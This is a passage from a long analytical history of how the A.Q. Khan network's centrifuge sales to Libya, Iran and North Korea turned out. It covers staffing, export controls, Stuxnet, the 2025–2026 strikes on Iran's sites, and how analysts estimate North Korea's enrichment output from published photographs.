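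Observers still disagree about how much the seizure mattered. American officials presented it as the breakthrough. The Mail & Guardian reported that IAEA officials contested this and believed that Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself, as a sign of good faith. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2004, a speaker noted that some commentators credited American military power in Iraq for Libya's decision. NTI lists several probable causes: the damage done by sanctions, the slow and expensive progress of the programme, the wish to end Libya's isolation, the fate of Iraq, and the seizure, which may have convinced Libya that further purchases would be difficult. According to Braut-Hegghammer's chronology, the outline of the deal already existed when the ship was stopped, so the seizure cannot have started the process, but it probably hastened the decision and strengthened the Western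 side's bargaining position in the last weeks.

Between January and March 2004 the centrifuges and the sensitive equipment went to the United States. The first airlift carried about 25 tonnes.

### Why the purchases came to so little

When Libya's programme ended, American officials called it "robust" and "enormous". Two years later, a presidential commission on intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler". The evidence supports both descriptions, which raises the question of why Libya achieved so little with so much equipment.

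A shortage of skilled people is the best-supported explanation. The Libyans gave it as their reason for refusing Khan in 1984, and it fits every later stage. The expert worked for a decade without success, running a ready-made machine took three years, and nobody was trained in assembly. Braut-Hegghammer traces the shortage to the state itself. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, an introduction to a seminar on her book, summarises her thesis that state capacity, meaning a government's ability to plan and run complicated projects, strongly influenced how the Iraqi and Libyan programmes turned out. Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's institutions in the 1970s to concentrate power in his own hands. This left him with nobody who could check his scientists' work, and they passed on only selected information. Braut-Hegghammer's Wilson Center article *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes the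 programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another.

As part of the same pattern, the IAEA found that Libya repeatedly changed which government bodies ran the programme between 1986 and 2003. These reorganisations did harm, since a programme that loses its records also loses what it learned from its failures. But one man, whom Braut-Hegghammer identifies as Matuq Muhammad Matuq, ran the programme from 1995 until the end, so instability at the top does not explain why the L-1 cascades remained unfinished.

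The embargo explains less than Libya implied. It came after the foreign expert's project had already failed, and the network still delivered 20 machines in 1997, under UN sanctions that the Security Council did not vote to end until 2003. The embargo probably did delay Libya between 1992 and 1995 and deprive it of the equipment waiting in Dubai. Since Libya could not make good use of a similar delivery in 1997, an earlier one would probably not have changed much, except by giving it more time to learn.

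Libya's commitment is harder to judge, because the regime spent freely. Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of her book *Unclear Physics*, describes both the Libyan and the Iraqi programmes as well funded. Libya had plenty of money, but Braut-Hegghammer finds its commitment lacking in other ways. The regime did not train enough people, and from the 1990s one faction wanted the bomb while another wanted to use the programme to repair relations with the West. She calls this hedging, or keeping an option open without pursuing it wholeheartedly. According to the VCDNP, a Vienna research centre where she presented the book, she argued that neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein made nuclear weapons his top priority. Anderson Peck, in an article for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, cites her finding that Libyan officials came to see nuclear weapons as a "passive deterrent unable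 to yield positive results". Some people around the programme also allegedly made money from the black-market deals, which would help explain why Libya kept placing large orders while it neglected to train technicians.

Libya stopped too early to have finished the L-2 plant, but that does not explain why its L-1 cascades were incomplete. Parts for the L-2 plant had been arriving for only a year, and no country could have built a working plant of 10,000 machines in that time. The L-1s had been in Libya since 1997, and the only interruption to work on them was a move that Libya itself ordered.

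### Whether the turnkey plant could have worked

Albright and Hinderstein argued in 2006 that Libya could still have been making significant amounts of HEU by the end of the decade if the programme had continued and the network had stayed hidden. They reasoned that Libya's own weakness would have mattered less than before, because the network was going to supply the whole plant and help with any trouble in assembling and running it.

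Other estimates from the time were similar. According to Braut-Hegghammer, IAEA inspectors thought that in late 2003 Libya was three to four years from starting the plant and would also have to find people to run it. Albright himself said in 2004 that Libya was "several years" from a bomb. Matuq and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam later told Braut-Hegghammer that the programme had been five years from the weapons threshold, which she considers clearly unrealistic. Both men had an interest in making the concession look valuable. Other Libyan officials told her that there had not been much of a programme and Libya had done well out of the deal.

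All of these forecasts depend on deliveries that had not happened. None of the rotating parts, which were the hardest to make, had arrived. The plant also needed uranium in the form of a gas. Libya had agreed to buy 20 tonnes of it from the network but received about two, which according to NTI suited a pilot plant, and it had no way of making more. In 1986 it had bought a uranium-processing facility from a Japanese company, but the facility arrived in modules without assembly or operating instructions and could not perform the final step that produces the gas. Libya kept the modules in storage until 1998 and tested them only without uranium. The network had also promised to supply the means of producing the gas, but Libya never received them.

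Outside engineers could have made up for some of these gaps, and Albright knew the network's suppliers better than almost anybody outside it. With enough of those engineers living in Libya, the plant might have had some working cascades by 2010. But in a plant of 10,000 machines, centrifuges would have kept breaking down, and the network would have had to provide people to diagnose the failures and make replacements for as long as the plant ran. Libya had owned 20 of the network's machines since 1997 and never got a cascade of them running.

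## Iran: from drawings in 1987 to thousands of machines

Iran and Libya bought the same old model of centrifuge from the Khan network. Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment that Iran received between 1994 and 1996, according to the IAEA's 2007 report to its governing board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. Libya never completed a cascade, whereas Iran was enriching uranium in one by April 2006 and had 18 at its main plant by November 2007. Iran had received its first drawings in 1987 but did not run a centrifuge with uranium gas until 12 years later.

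### How the dates became known

Nearly everything the public knows about the early years comes from what Iran told the IAEA, and Iran changed its account several times. In August 2002, sources outside government revealed that it was building enrichment plants at Natanz, in central Iran. Iran confirmed this in February 2003. It said that the programme had begun only in 1997 and relied on published literature and computer modelling, and that Iran had never put uranium gas into a machine. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that the agency's centrifuge specialists did not believe this, because no other country had developed centrifuges that way.

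Iran then corrected its account in stages. In August 2003 it moved the start of the programme back to 1985 and admitted that it had received centrifuge drawings around 1987. In October it admitted testing machines with 1.9 kg of uranium gas from an undeclared purchase in 1991, having previously blamed leaking valves for the missing gas. In January 2004 it acknowledged that it also had drawings of the P-2, which it dated first to 1994, then to about 1995 and finally to 1996. Meanwhile it had moved equipment out of the Tehran workshop where the tests took place, and renovated part of the building before inspectors could take samples there.

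By late 2007 the IAEA was better able to judge Iran's account. Its staff had interviewed members of the network, traced purchases independently, and seen a handwritten page listing the network's 1987 offer. They had also seen a letter to the prime minister from the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state body in charge of the programme. Using the same scale as for Libya, the agency judged Iran's account of the 1987 purchase "consistent" with its other information, and the account of the laboratory work up to 1993 only "not inconsistent". The dates of the purchases are therefore fairly reliable, but Iran's description of how little it did at first with what it bought is less so, since it had a reason to make its secret programme look small.

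### Two machines in pieces, 1987 to 1993

Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. Before the 1979 revolution it signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with Western companies, which did not fulfil them after the revolution. In the mid-1980s it tried and failed to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. It obtained technology for processing uranium from China, but could not get any other facilities for making nuclear fuel from abroad. Iranian officials told the IAEA that this was why they decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market.

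The AEOI began by searching the technical literature in 1985. On 28 February 1987 its president asked the prime minister to approve the centrifuge project, adding that the work "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the request on 5 March. By Iran's account, the network then delivered drawings, specifications and some parts of two disassembled centrifuges. Testing began at a research centre in Tehran in 1988.

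Iran said that for the next five years the project had three researchers, who tried to understand how the machine behaved, how to assemble it and how to make its parts in Iran. They ran into technical problems but, by Iran's account, did not ask the network for help. If this account is accurate, Iran was working from plans and parts without expert advice. Pakistan, which also started from copied plans, needed about six years to finish its centrifuge design, but it had Khan himself, a full laboratory and many European suppliers. After the same length of time, Iran still had no reliable machine.

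### The second deal, 1993 to 1999

Iran said that the network approached an Iranian company in 1993, on its own initiative, with a new offer. The company's contact took the offer to the head of the state planning organisation, who sat on the country's atomic energy council, and the AEOI took it up. The IAEA could not confirm which side had approached the other first. Members of the network and Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the events leading up to the deal, and each side had a reason to say the other had started it.

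The goods came in two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996. They included parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, from Pakistan's surplus, and a second set of P-1 drawings. The IAEA, which had examined the drawings, described this set only as "apparently duplicate" in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). But Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, a report for the monitoring project Iran Watch, describe the first designs as incomplete and the later ones as fuller. An incomplete first set would explain part of Iran's slow start.

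The number of parts is also uncertain. In 2003 Iran said it had obtained about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units from abroad up to 1997. For 500 machines, 2,000 components would be only four each, and a complete centrifuge contains many more. Either the shipments contained only a few kinds of part and Iran had to make the rest, or the figure of 2,000 omitted many parts.

Iran's engineers had concentrated on getting one centrifuge to work, but machines kept crashing. They blamed the imported parts, and Iran complained about the quality. The network seems to have accepted the complaint. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, it gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings as compensation, which network members confirmed to the IAEA. In 1997 it sent replacements for one batch of poor components.

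Some of the parts were also second-hand. Inspectors took about 300 samples at Iranian sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium on imported components. Iran said the particles were already on the components when they arrived. In 2004 the IAEA thought the evidence tended on balance to support this, but it had not yet ruled out other explanations.

Iran now had people to consult, unlike in the first years. It reported 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and a former AEOI official told inspectors that the talks covered technical questions. But Iran also said it had received no training and no foreign help in assembling centrifuges. The IAEA asked why no AEOI official had met the network after June 1999. Iran's engineers first put uranium gas into a centrifuge that year, which suggests that they needed the network less by then.

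Albright and Hinderstein inferred from the size of the mid-1990s order that Iran had settled on a design and was ready to assemble a pilot plant and build centrifuges in large numbers. Iran probably had settled on a design, but they overestimated its readiness. For several years afterwards it still could not reliably make parts or complete machines, and the questions its staff put to the network support its account of those difficulties.

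### From one machine to a cascade

In 1995 the AEOI moved the work to a workshop belonging to one of its companies, Kalaye Electric. The team grew after 1997, and from about 1998 a university in Tehran contributed theoretical and experimental studies. In 1998 the engineers ran a centrifuge with a harmless gas in place of uranium. They tested with uranium in 1999 and ran up to 19 machines with it in 2002. The highest enrichment Iran declared was 1.2% uranium-235, against about 0.7% in natural uranium.

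Iran had bought about a tonne of uranium gas in 1991, and these tests used less than two kilograms of it. For eight years it had far more gas than it needed for a first experiment, so the obstacle to testing sooner must have been the machines.

Construction at Natanz started in 2001. Iran planned a pilot plant of about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant of more than 50,000, although it had not yet run even 20 machines with uranium. Libya had similarly ordered thousands of centrifuges after testing one. But Iran could make all of the P-1's parts itself by about 2002, so it did not need a foreign supplier to deliver everything.

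When Iran showed Natanz to inspectors in February 2003, it had installed the casings of more than 100 centrifuges in the pilot plant. On 25 June it fed uranium gas into a single machine there, and on 19 August it started testing a cascade of ten. By October it was finishing a cascade of 164 machines, the standard size of its production units. On 10 November, under pressure from the IAEA's governing board, it suspended enrichment, and the new cascade stopped.

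Diplomats spent the next two years arguing about what the suspension covered. At first Iran did not include the manufacture of parts. In February 2004 it agreed to stop that too, but said that three private companies would continue because of contract disputes. In June it told the IAEA that it would resume making parts and assembling centrifuges. By 10 October it had assembled 135 more rotors, bringing the total at Natanz to 1,274. In November it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to extend the suspension to all enrichment-related work.

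Wood and colleagues describe failed attempts in this period to persuade Iran to give up enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel supplies and reactor technology. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency in 2005 and made the centrifuge programme a popular cause. Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, completed the 164-centrifuge cascade in March and produced a very small amount of low-enriched uranium with it in April.

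The table gives the main steps, taken from the three IAEA reports, with the last cascade dates of 2006 from Voûte and Lincy.

| Date | Step | Years since the 1987 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Drawings and some parts of two machines | 0 |
| March 1994 | First shipment of the second deal | 7 |
| July 1996 | Second shipment; P-2 drawings the same year | 9 |
| 1998 | First test with a gas other than uranium | 11 |
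| 1999 | First test with uranium gas | 12 |
| 2002 | Up to 19 machines tested with uranium gas | 15 |
| August 2003 | Cascade of 10 machines | 16 |
| November 2003 | Suspension | 16 |
| March–April 2006 | First cascade of 164 machines completed and producing | 19 |
| November 2007 | 18 cascades, or 2,952 machines, at the main plant | 20 |

### Why it took 19 years

The suspension is the easiest cause to measure. It lasted 26 months, from November 2003 to January 2006, about a ninth of the whole period. Iran's engineers had almost finished the 164-machine cascade when they stopped, so they would probably have had it running in early 2004, about 17 years after the first purchase. The pause was a political decision, so it is not evidence of the engineers' ability.

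Iran's engineers lost less than 26 months of work to the pause. By October 2004 they had assembled 1,274 rotors, enough to fill more than seven cascades if all of them were good. But they missed practice in running the machines, which stockpiling parts could not replace. Iran also kept building a plant at Isfahan to make its own uranium gas. A foreign contractor was to have built it, but the contract fell through in 1997, and Iran kept the designs and built the plant itself. It started testing the plant in March 2004 and had made about 266 tonnes of gas by November 2007.

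The delay was due more to a lack of people than to anything else. Three researchers could hardly have developed a centrifuge industry, and by Iran's account staffing stayed low until 1997. Within two years of the staff growing, a machine was running with uranium gas. The centrifuge work also competed with other projects for money and talent. Iran ran a separate programme to enrich uranium with lasers from 1991, and officials told the IAEA that in the 1980s they had considered a reactor that needs no enriched fuel, because they did not know whether enrichment would succeed.

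It is hard to tell how much of the progress after 1997 came from extra staff, because other things changed around the same time. The second shipment had arrived in 1996, the replacement parts came in 1997, and technical meetings with the network continued until 1999. The progress could be credited to this help from Khan's network or to Iran's own engineers, including the new recruits and the university. The IAEA's findings do not settle the matter, but they do show that drawings and a few parts led to very little in the first six years, when Iran had neither the people nor continuing contact with the network.

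Iran's laser programme gives a hint of how much working with experienced people helped. A foreign supplier equipped a laser laboratory in Tehran in the early 1990s and sent its own scientists. The IAEA concluded from laboratory documents and interviews that the equipment worked fairly well until 1994, when those scientists finished their work. This is weak evidence from one laboratory, and the equipment may just have aged, but it fits the pattern of the early centrifuge work, when Iran had nobody experienced on hand.

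Poor parts caused trouble in the mid-1990s, but they don't explain Iran's slow progress before 1994, when it had received hardly any parts. They also mattered less once Iran could make its own. They may even have helped, because engineers who had to find out why a machine crashed, and then replace imported components with Iranian ones, would have learned more than engineers who received working machines. Libya, for example, received 20 assembled machines in 1997 and learned little from them.

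To keep the project secret, the AEOI left out the universities for roughly the first ten years, which slowed the work by cutting it off from many of the people who might have helped. The head of centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001 could show inspectors only his personal notebooks and no detailed technical reports. That may reflect secrecy, careless management or a wish to hide things from the IAEA, but if the notebooks were the main record, new staff would have had to learn most of the job from him.

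The effect of export controls is the hardest to estimate. Governments refused to sell Iran nuclear technology openly, so it turned to the Khan network, which left it with old goods and little support. Controls also hampered the later P-2 work. A contractor bought 150 of one specialised component, but suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more. Voûte and Lincy write that trade restrictions and sanctions slowed Iran's centrifuge development but have had less effect as its own industry has improved. Nobody can say how many years the controls added, because that would require knowing what Iran would have done with three researchers and a free choice of suppliers.

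### The IR-1 in large numbers

Iran took nearly two decades to build its first 164 machines, but once that cascade worked, it added others quickly. The main Natanz plant went from two cascades in early 2007 to 18 on 3 November, a gain of 2,600 machines in nine months, or about ten a day. Workshops that could make the parts, people who had assembled hundreds of rotors and a stock of finished rotors all helped.

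The machines performed poorly for their number. Iran had fed about 1,240 kg of uranium gas into the plant since February 2007, less than the IAEA expected for a plant of that design. Iran reported enrichment of up to 4.8%, while the highest level in the agency's samples was 4.0%. The agency did not explain the low feed rate. Operators often run a new plant gently while they are learning, and Iran's may also have feared breaking the machines.

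Voûte and Lincy put the IR-1's output in a cascade at about 0.8 SWU a year per machine, based on IAEA-reported performance. Iran claimed 2 to 3 SWU. At 0.8, the 2,952 machines of November 2007 would have provided about 2,400 SWU a year if they had all run continuously, compared with 5,900 to 8,900 on Iran's figures. Western intelligence agencies had credited Pakistan with at least 9,000 SWU fifteen years earlier. A plant-wide average reflects broken machines, interruptions and cautious operation as well as design quality, so the low figure does not show that the centrifuge itself was that much worse than Iran said. But a plant's actual output is more useful for judging a programme.

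Many IR-1s broke, so Iran made more than it used. In August 2021 it was still running about 6,000 of them and had thousands in storage. Centrifuges of the kind Khan sold need constant replacement, and Iran was the first of his customers known to have built an industry that could make enough of them.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that interferes with the control systems of a centrifuge plant. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Analysts found the damage hard to judge because the machines in Iran's plant failed all the time anyway.

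There was good evidence that the Stuxnet worm targeted Natanz, because it was designed to act only on equipment grouped like the cascades there. The evidence of damage came mostly from IAEA inspectors, who regularly counted the installed machines. In December 2010, Albright's institute compared these counts and estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 or early 2010. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its machines each year, which would be about 800 of the 8,700 or so then installed. A loss of 1,000 within a few months was far above that rate.

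The excess is suggestive, but inspectors cannot tell why machines are missing just by counting the empty places. Iran could have withdrawn a bad batch, or lost several cascades to an accident or an operator's mistake. Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, which confirms some damage but not its extent. In a 2013 article in RUSI's journal, Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for a serious effect was circumstantial and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the same period.

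Analysts can therefore be nearly certain that the worm was aimed at Natanz and fairly confident that it broke machines there. The figure of 1,000 is much less certain, because it includes an unknown number of ordinary failures. Stuxnet does not explain why the IR-1 produced so little. The IAEA had noted the low feed rate in 2007, two years before the large removal. The security company Symantec later found an early version of the worm dating from about that time, so interference in 2007 cannot be ruled out, but output per machine stayed low long after Iran learned of the attack.

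### Machines developed in Iran

Iran says it left the P-2 drawings it received in 1996 unused for six years. Its officials attributed the delay to a shortage of specialists, changes in the AEOI's management, the need to solve the P-1's problems first, and a lack of the skills to make such a demanding machine. In 2002 the AEOI hired a private company in Tehran. The company's owner decided that Iran could not manufacture part of the design, so he modified it, made seven rotors and tested them without uranium. The AEOI ended the contract in March 2003.

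In 2004 the IAEA was suspicious of the six-year gap because the contractor had made his changes so soon after he had, by his account, first seen the drawings. By 2007 the agency had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts, and it accepted the account of the declared work. It did not rule out that someone had studied the drawings earlier.

This work produced a series of centrifuges that Iran numbered upwards from the IR-2. Voûte and Lincy date the first tests of two experimental models to the first half of 2008, and the first tests of the IR-2m and IR-4, which Iran later used in large numbers, to early 2009. They trace the experimental models to the P-2 documents, so Iranian engineers adapted a design from the network and then moved further from it with each model.

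Iran took 12 years to get from the P-2 drawings to the first tests, as long as it had taken to get from the first P-1 drawings to the first uranium test. But it did no declared work on the P-2 for the first six of those years and suspended enrichment for more than two of the other six. Its engineers needed fewer working years for the harder P-2, as one would expect after they had learned on the P-1.

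Moving from tests to production took longer. Iran started installing IR-2m centrifuges at the main Natanz plant in early 2013 and had six cascades in place by August, but did not enrich uranium in them. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers let it test advanced models but not use them to build up a stock of enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In November 2020 the IAEA reported the first production cascade of IR-2m machines. From April 2021, Iran used IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges to enrich uranium up to 60%.

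In August 2021, Iran was running about 6,000 IR-1s and roughly 900 IR-2ms in production. Outside experts estimated that an IR-2m did about 3 to 4 SWU a year, while Iran claimed up to 6. On the experts' figures, the 900 newer machines did between half and three quarters as much separative work as the 6,000 IR-1s. Iran has claimed higher outputs for later models, up to 40 or 50 SWU for the IR-9, of which it was testing one in early 2021. Voûte and Lincy warn that newer models are not necessarily better made or more reliable. They also think politics and the wish for a stronger negotiating position may have influenced when Iran installed some of its machines.

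By late November 2024, Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges operating at its Natanz and Fordow plants, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing a Reuters account of an IAEA report. It planned to add over 6,000 more, including a cascade of 1,152 IR-6 machines that might have been its largest ever. It had also finished installing 18 cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at the main plant, but the IAEA confirmed on 26 November that Iran had not fed any uranium into them. Iran was therefore using fewer centrifuges than it had installed, as had been the case in 2013.

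### The strikes and the missing information

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency. The same day, Iran told the agency of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

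Just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons-grade. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The IAEA has been unable to verify the location of any of this uranium since the attacks.

The strikes did great damage to the centrifuges. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, reported that Albright's institute had concluded that the strikes destroyed or disabled every machine installed at the three enrichment plants known to inspectors, and badly hurt Iran's ability to make more. The Arms Control Association wrote in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that some centrifuges had probably survived, possibly at a plant that inspectors had never visited. The two judgements are compatible, because Albright's institute was counting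 machines installed at known sites. Iran had made centrifuges for years in workshops that the IAEA could not always monitor, so it may have had others in storage.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement signed in Cairo in September was meant to restart inspections, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

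Israel and the United States started a second war on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides had still not reached a settlement in November. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in September 2026 inspectors were able to visit the Bushehr nuclear power station but none of the other sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

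The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that nothing indicated that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) ("Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors"). Without inspectors on the ground, he could hardly have known about work inside tunnels or at undeclared sites. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, noted that the agency had also lost track of Iran's enrichment capacity, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many working centrifuges it has.

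The Isfahan plant is the largest gap. In September 2026 a group of Western governments complained in a joint statement that Iran had not even told the agency exactly where the plant was (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, where Grossi thought in March that Iran was keeping a significant amount of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency reported on 13 November that it did not know the plant's location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

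## North Korea: the recipient that built an industry

In November 2006, few observers believed that North Korea had a working enrichment plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for members of the US Congress. Iran had first produced enriched uranium in a full cascade seven months earlier. In 2010, North Korean officials showed an American scientist 2,000 centrifuges, and analysts now estimate that the country has at least 17,000.

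Outsiders know far less about how North Korea built its centrifuge industry than about how Libya failed, because Libya opened its sites to inspectors. No outsider has examined a North Korean centrifuge, the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009, and the government has never said what it bought. Accounts of the transfer therefore come from Pakistani officials, Khan and Western intelligence agencies, none of them neutral.

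### Missiles and centrifuges

North Korea was probably interested in enrichment before it dealt with Khan. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) describes signs of research from the late 1980s, when the country bought vacuum equipment from European companies that were also involved in the Iranian, Iraqi, Libyan and Pakistani programmes. Heinonen, who once ran the IAEA's inspections, writes that the early work ran into difficulties, as it had in Iran and Libya, and that North Korea then turned to Pakistan.

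North Korea's link to Khan came through missile deals with Pakistan. By the 1980s, North Korea had learned to copy the Soviet Scud and was exporting missiles. Pakistan wanted the Nodong, a longer-range missile that could reach major Indian cities. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, whose father had recruited Khan, went to Pyongyang in December 1993, and Pakistan flew its own version of the Nodong in April 1998. Khan's laboratory ran both the missile project and the centrifuge plant, so the same people dealt with the North Koreans on both.

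*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes the exchange between North Korea and Pakistan as a barter of missiles for enrichment technology. Pakistan had reason to barter because its foreign currency reserves in 1996 covered only about three weeks of imports. North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, and enrichment offered another source of bomb material that would be hard to spot by satellite.

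Pakistan's government insisted that it had paid cash for North Korea's missiles. *Pakistan's nuclear links with North Korea* (The Hans India, 2018) describes another version, in which the state bought the missiles with money in 1993 and Khan sold centrifuges separately, without permission, between 1997 and 1999. The article counters that only Pakistan's military leadership could have allowed Khan to host North Korean nuclear scientists at his laboratory in 1999. Heinonen places the help under a missile technology agreement between the two governments and notes that the IAEA had information that nuclear cooperation was part of it. Pakistan also had good reason to prefer the cash version, because proof of a barter would have implicated its army and could have triggered American sanctions. It is therefore more likely that Pakistan gave nuclear help as part of a missile deal, although no contract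 or payment record has become public.

Pakistani President Pervez Musharraf said in February 2004 that his investigators had found transfers only to Iran and Libya, but in his 2006 memoir he admitted that Khan had also supplied North Korea. Heinonen puts the delivery at two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, some other equipment and a small amount of uranium gas. He dates it to some time after 1997, while others date it to 2000 or 2002. A Pakistani official involved in the investigation reportedly said that North Korea had ordered P-1 components from 1997 to 2000. A Japanese report claimed that Pakistan had exported 2,000 to 3,000 complete rotors, which would have given North Korea enough to start a plant. Nobody has confirmed this, and it is hard to reconcile with North Korea's large purchases of materials later.

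### The visitors at Kahuta

Khan apparently travelled to North Korea 13 times, but the North Koreans' presence in Pakistan probably mattered more. A Washington Post story of December 2009, reposted by the blog Starting Points (2009), quotes Khan as saying that ten North Korean experts lived inside the Kahuta complex with the approval of three army chiefs. By his account, they could visit all the workshops and talk freely with the engineers, including those who worked on the P-1 and more advanced machines.

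Khan was trying to show that the army had known what he was doing, so his word alone is weak evidence. He also said that North Korea had "quite likely" been running 3,000 or more centrifuges by 2002. Deccan Herald's *Pak helped N Korea build nukes* reports his claim that in 1999 his hosts showed him the parts of three finished warheads in a mountain tunnel. *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America's DPRK Policy* (2010), on 38 North, an American website about North Korea, warned against treating such stories as new revelations.

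Another document became public in 2011. Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) describes it as a one-page note to Khan from the official who managed North Korea's missile and nuclear trade. Khan had given it to a British journalist some time after 2004, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2011) asked why its release had taken so long.

The visits are better supported, because Musharraf also described them even though he wanted to blame Khan alone. He wrote that in 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come disguised as missile engineers and were getting "secret briefings". In *What I Found in North Korea* (2010), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also mentions reports that Khan's staff gave North Koreans hands-on training with centrifuges. Pakistan removed Khan as head of his laboratory in March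 2001, reportedly at American insistence.

North Korea has never confirmed any of this. American officials said that in October 2002 it had acknowledged an enrichment programme. In August 2003 it denied having one, and the following January a vice minister told American visitors that "we never admitted to one". As late as June 2004, a senior Chinese official said that Washington had not produced convincing evidence.

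Heinonen reports that uranium gas from North Korea reached Libya through Pakistan at about the time North Korea received its centrifuges. If so, North Korea could already make the gas, which Libya never learned to produce, and was supplying the network as well as buying from it.

### From two dozen machines to 2,000

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun a centrifuge programme in 2000 and had started seeking large quantities of materials in 2001. The agency believed North Korea was building a plant that could make enough HEU for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Heinonen, drawing on Albright's work, writes that purchases around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 P-2-type machines, and that later purchases up to 2008 could have supplied several thousand more. These are upper limits for the known purchases, because a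 country learning to make centrifuges spoils a great deal of material. They don't include any orders that went unnoticed.

Heinonen also estimated that North Korea could have had a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges by 2005 at the earliest, if nothing serious went wrong. He based this on the schedule of experienced developers, who allow about a year to test single machines, another for small cascades, a third for full-size cascades, and two more to build up the plant. North Korea would first have needed a research site, which nobody outside the country has found.

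In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors who were monitoring its plutonium plants, and that September it announced that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. On 12 November 2010, officials at the Yongbyon nuclear complex took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a building where none of them had expected to find centrifuges. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes more than a thousand centrifuges in two long halls, seen from an observation deck. The control room was as modern as an American one, though the rest of Yongbyon looked decades old. The guides hurried Hecker along, but told him that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, that these were not P-1s, and that the plant was already producing low-enriched uranium for a reactor under construction nearby.

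Hecker could not check whether the machines were running, but he concluded that they were or soon would be. He also concluded that the plant could make up to 40 kg of HEU a year if the North Koreans reconnected the cascades to produce it.

Hecker did not believe his hosts' account of how they had built the plant. They said they had started in April 2009 and finished a few days before he arrived. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, so the centrifuges must have gone in after that. But nobody could have learned to make 2,000 machines and run them in cascades in 19 months. He thought North Korea had built and operated the equipment elsewhere for years and then moved it.

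The officials also said they had made every component themselves. Hecker doubted this because he knew of no evidence that the country could produce some of the special materials, but he thought it quite likely that North Koreans had made at least some of the parts. The two dozen machines from Pakistan cannot account for 2,000, so North Korean workshops were probably making centrifuges in quantity by 2009, at least partly from imported materials. The only alternative explanation is the unconfirmed Japanese story about rotors, which could not account for the growth since then. In 2010 Hecker expected the need for imports to limit that growth. By 2024 the country had about six times as many machines as he had seen, so it had either kept its foreign suppliers or learned to do without them.

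### Estimating output from photographs

For 14 years after Hecker's visit, outsiders had only satellite images. State media then published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges in September 2024, January 2025 and June 2026. With the 2026 photographs, North Korea revealed an enrichment site for the third time, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*.

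Analysts first identify the building by comparing the interior in the photographs with satellite images, especially ones from the construction period, before the roof went on. They then measure the hall, count the cascades in the pictures and work out how many more would fit in the parts the camera did not show. The rest is multiplication:

HEU per year = cascades × centrifuges per cascade × SWU per centrifuge ÷ SWU needed per kilogram of HEU

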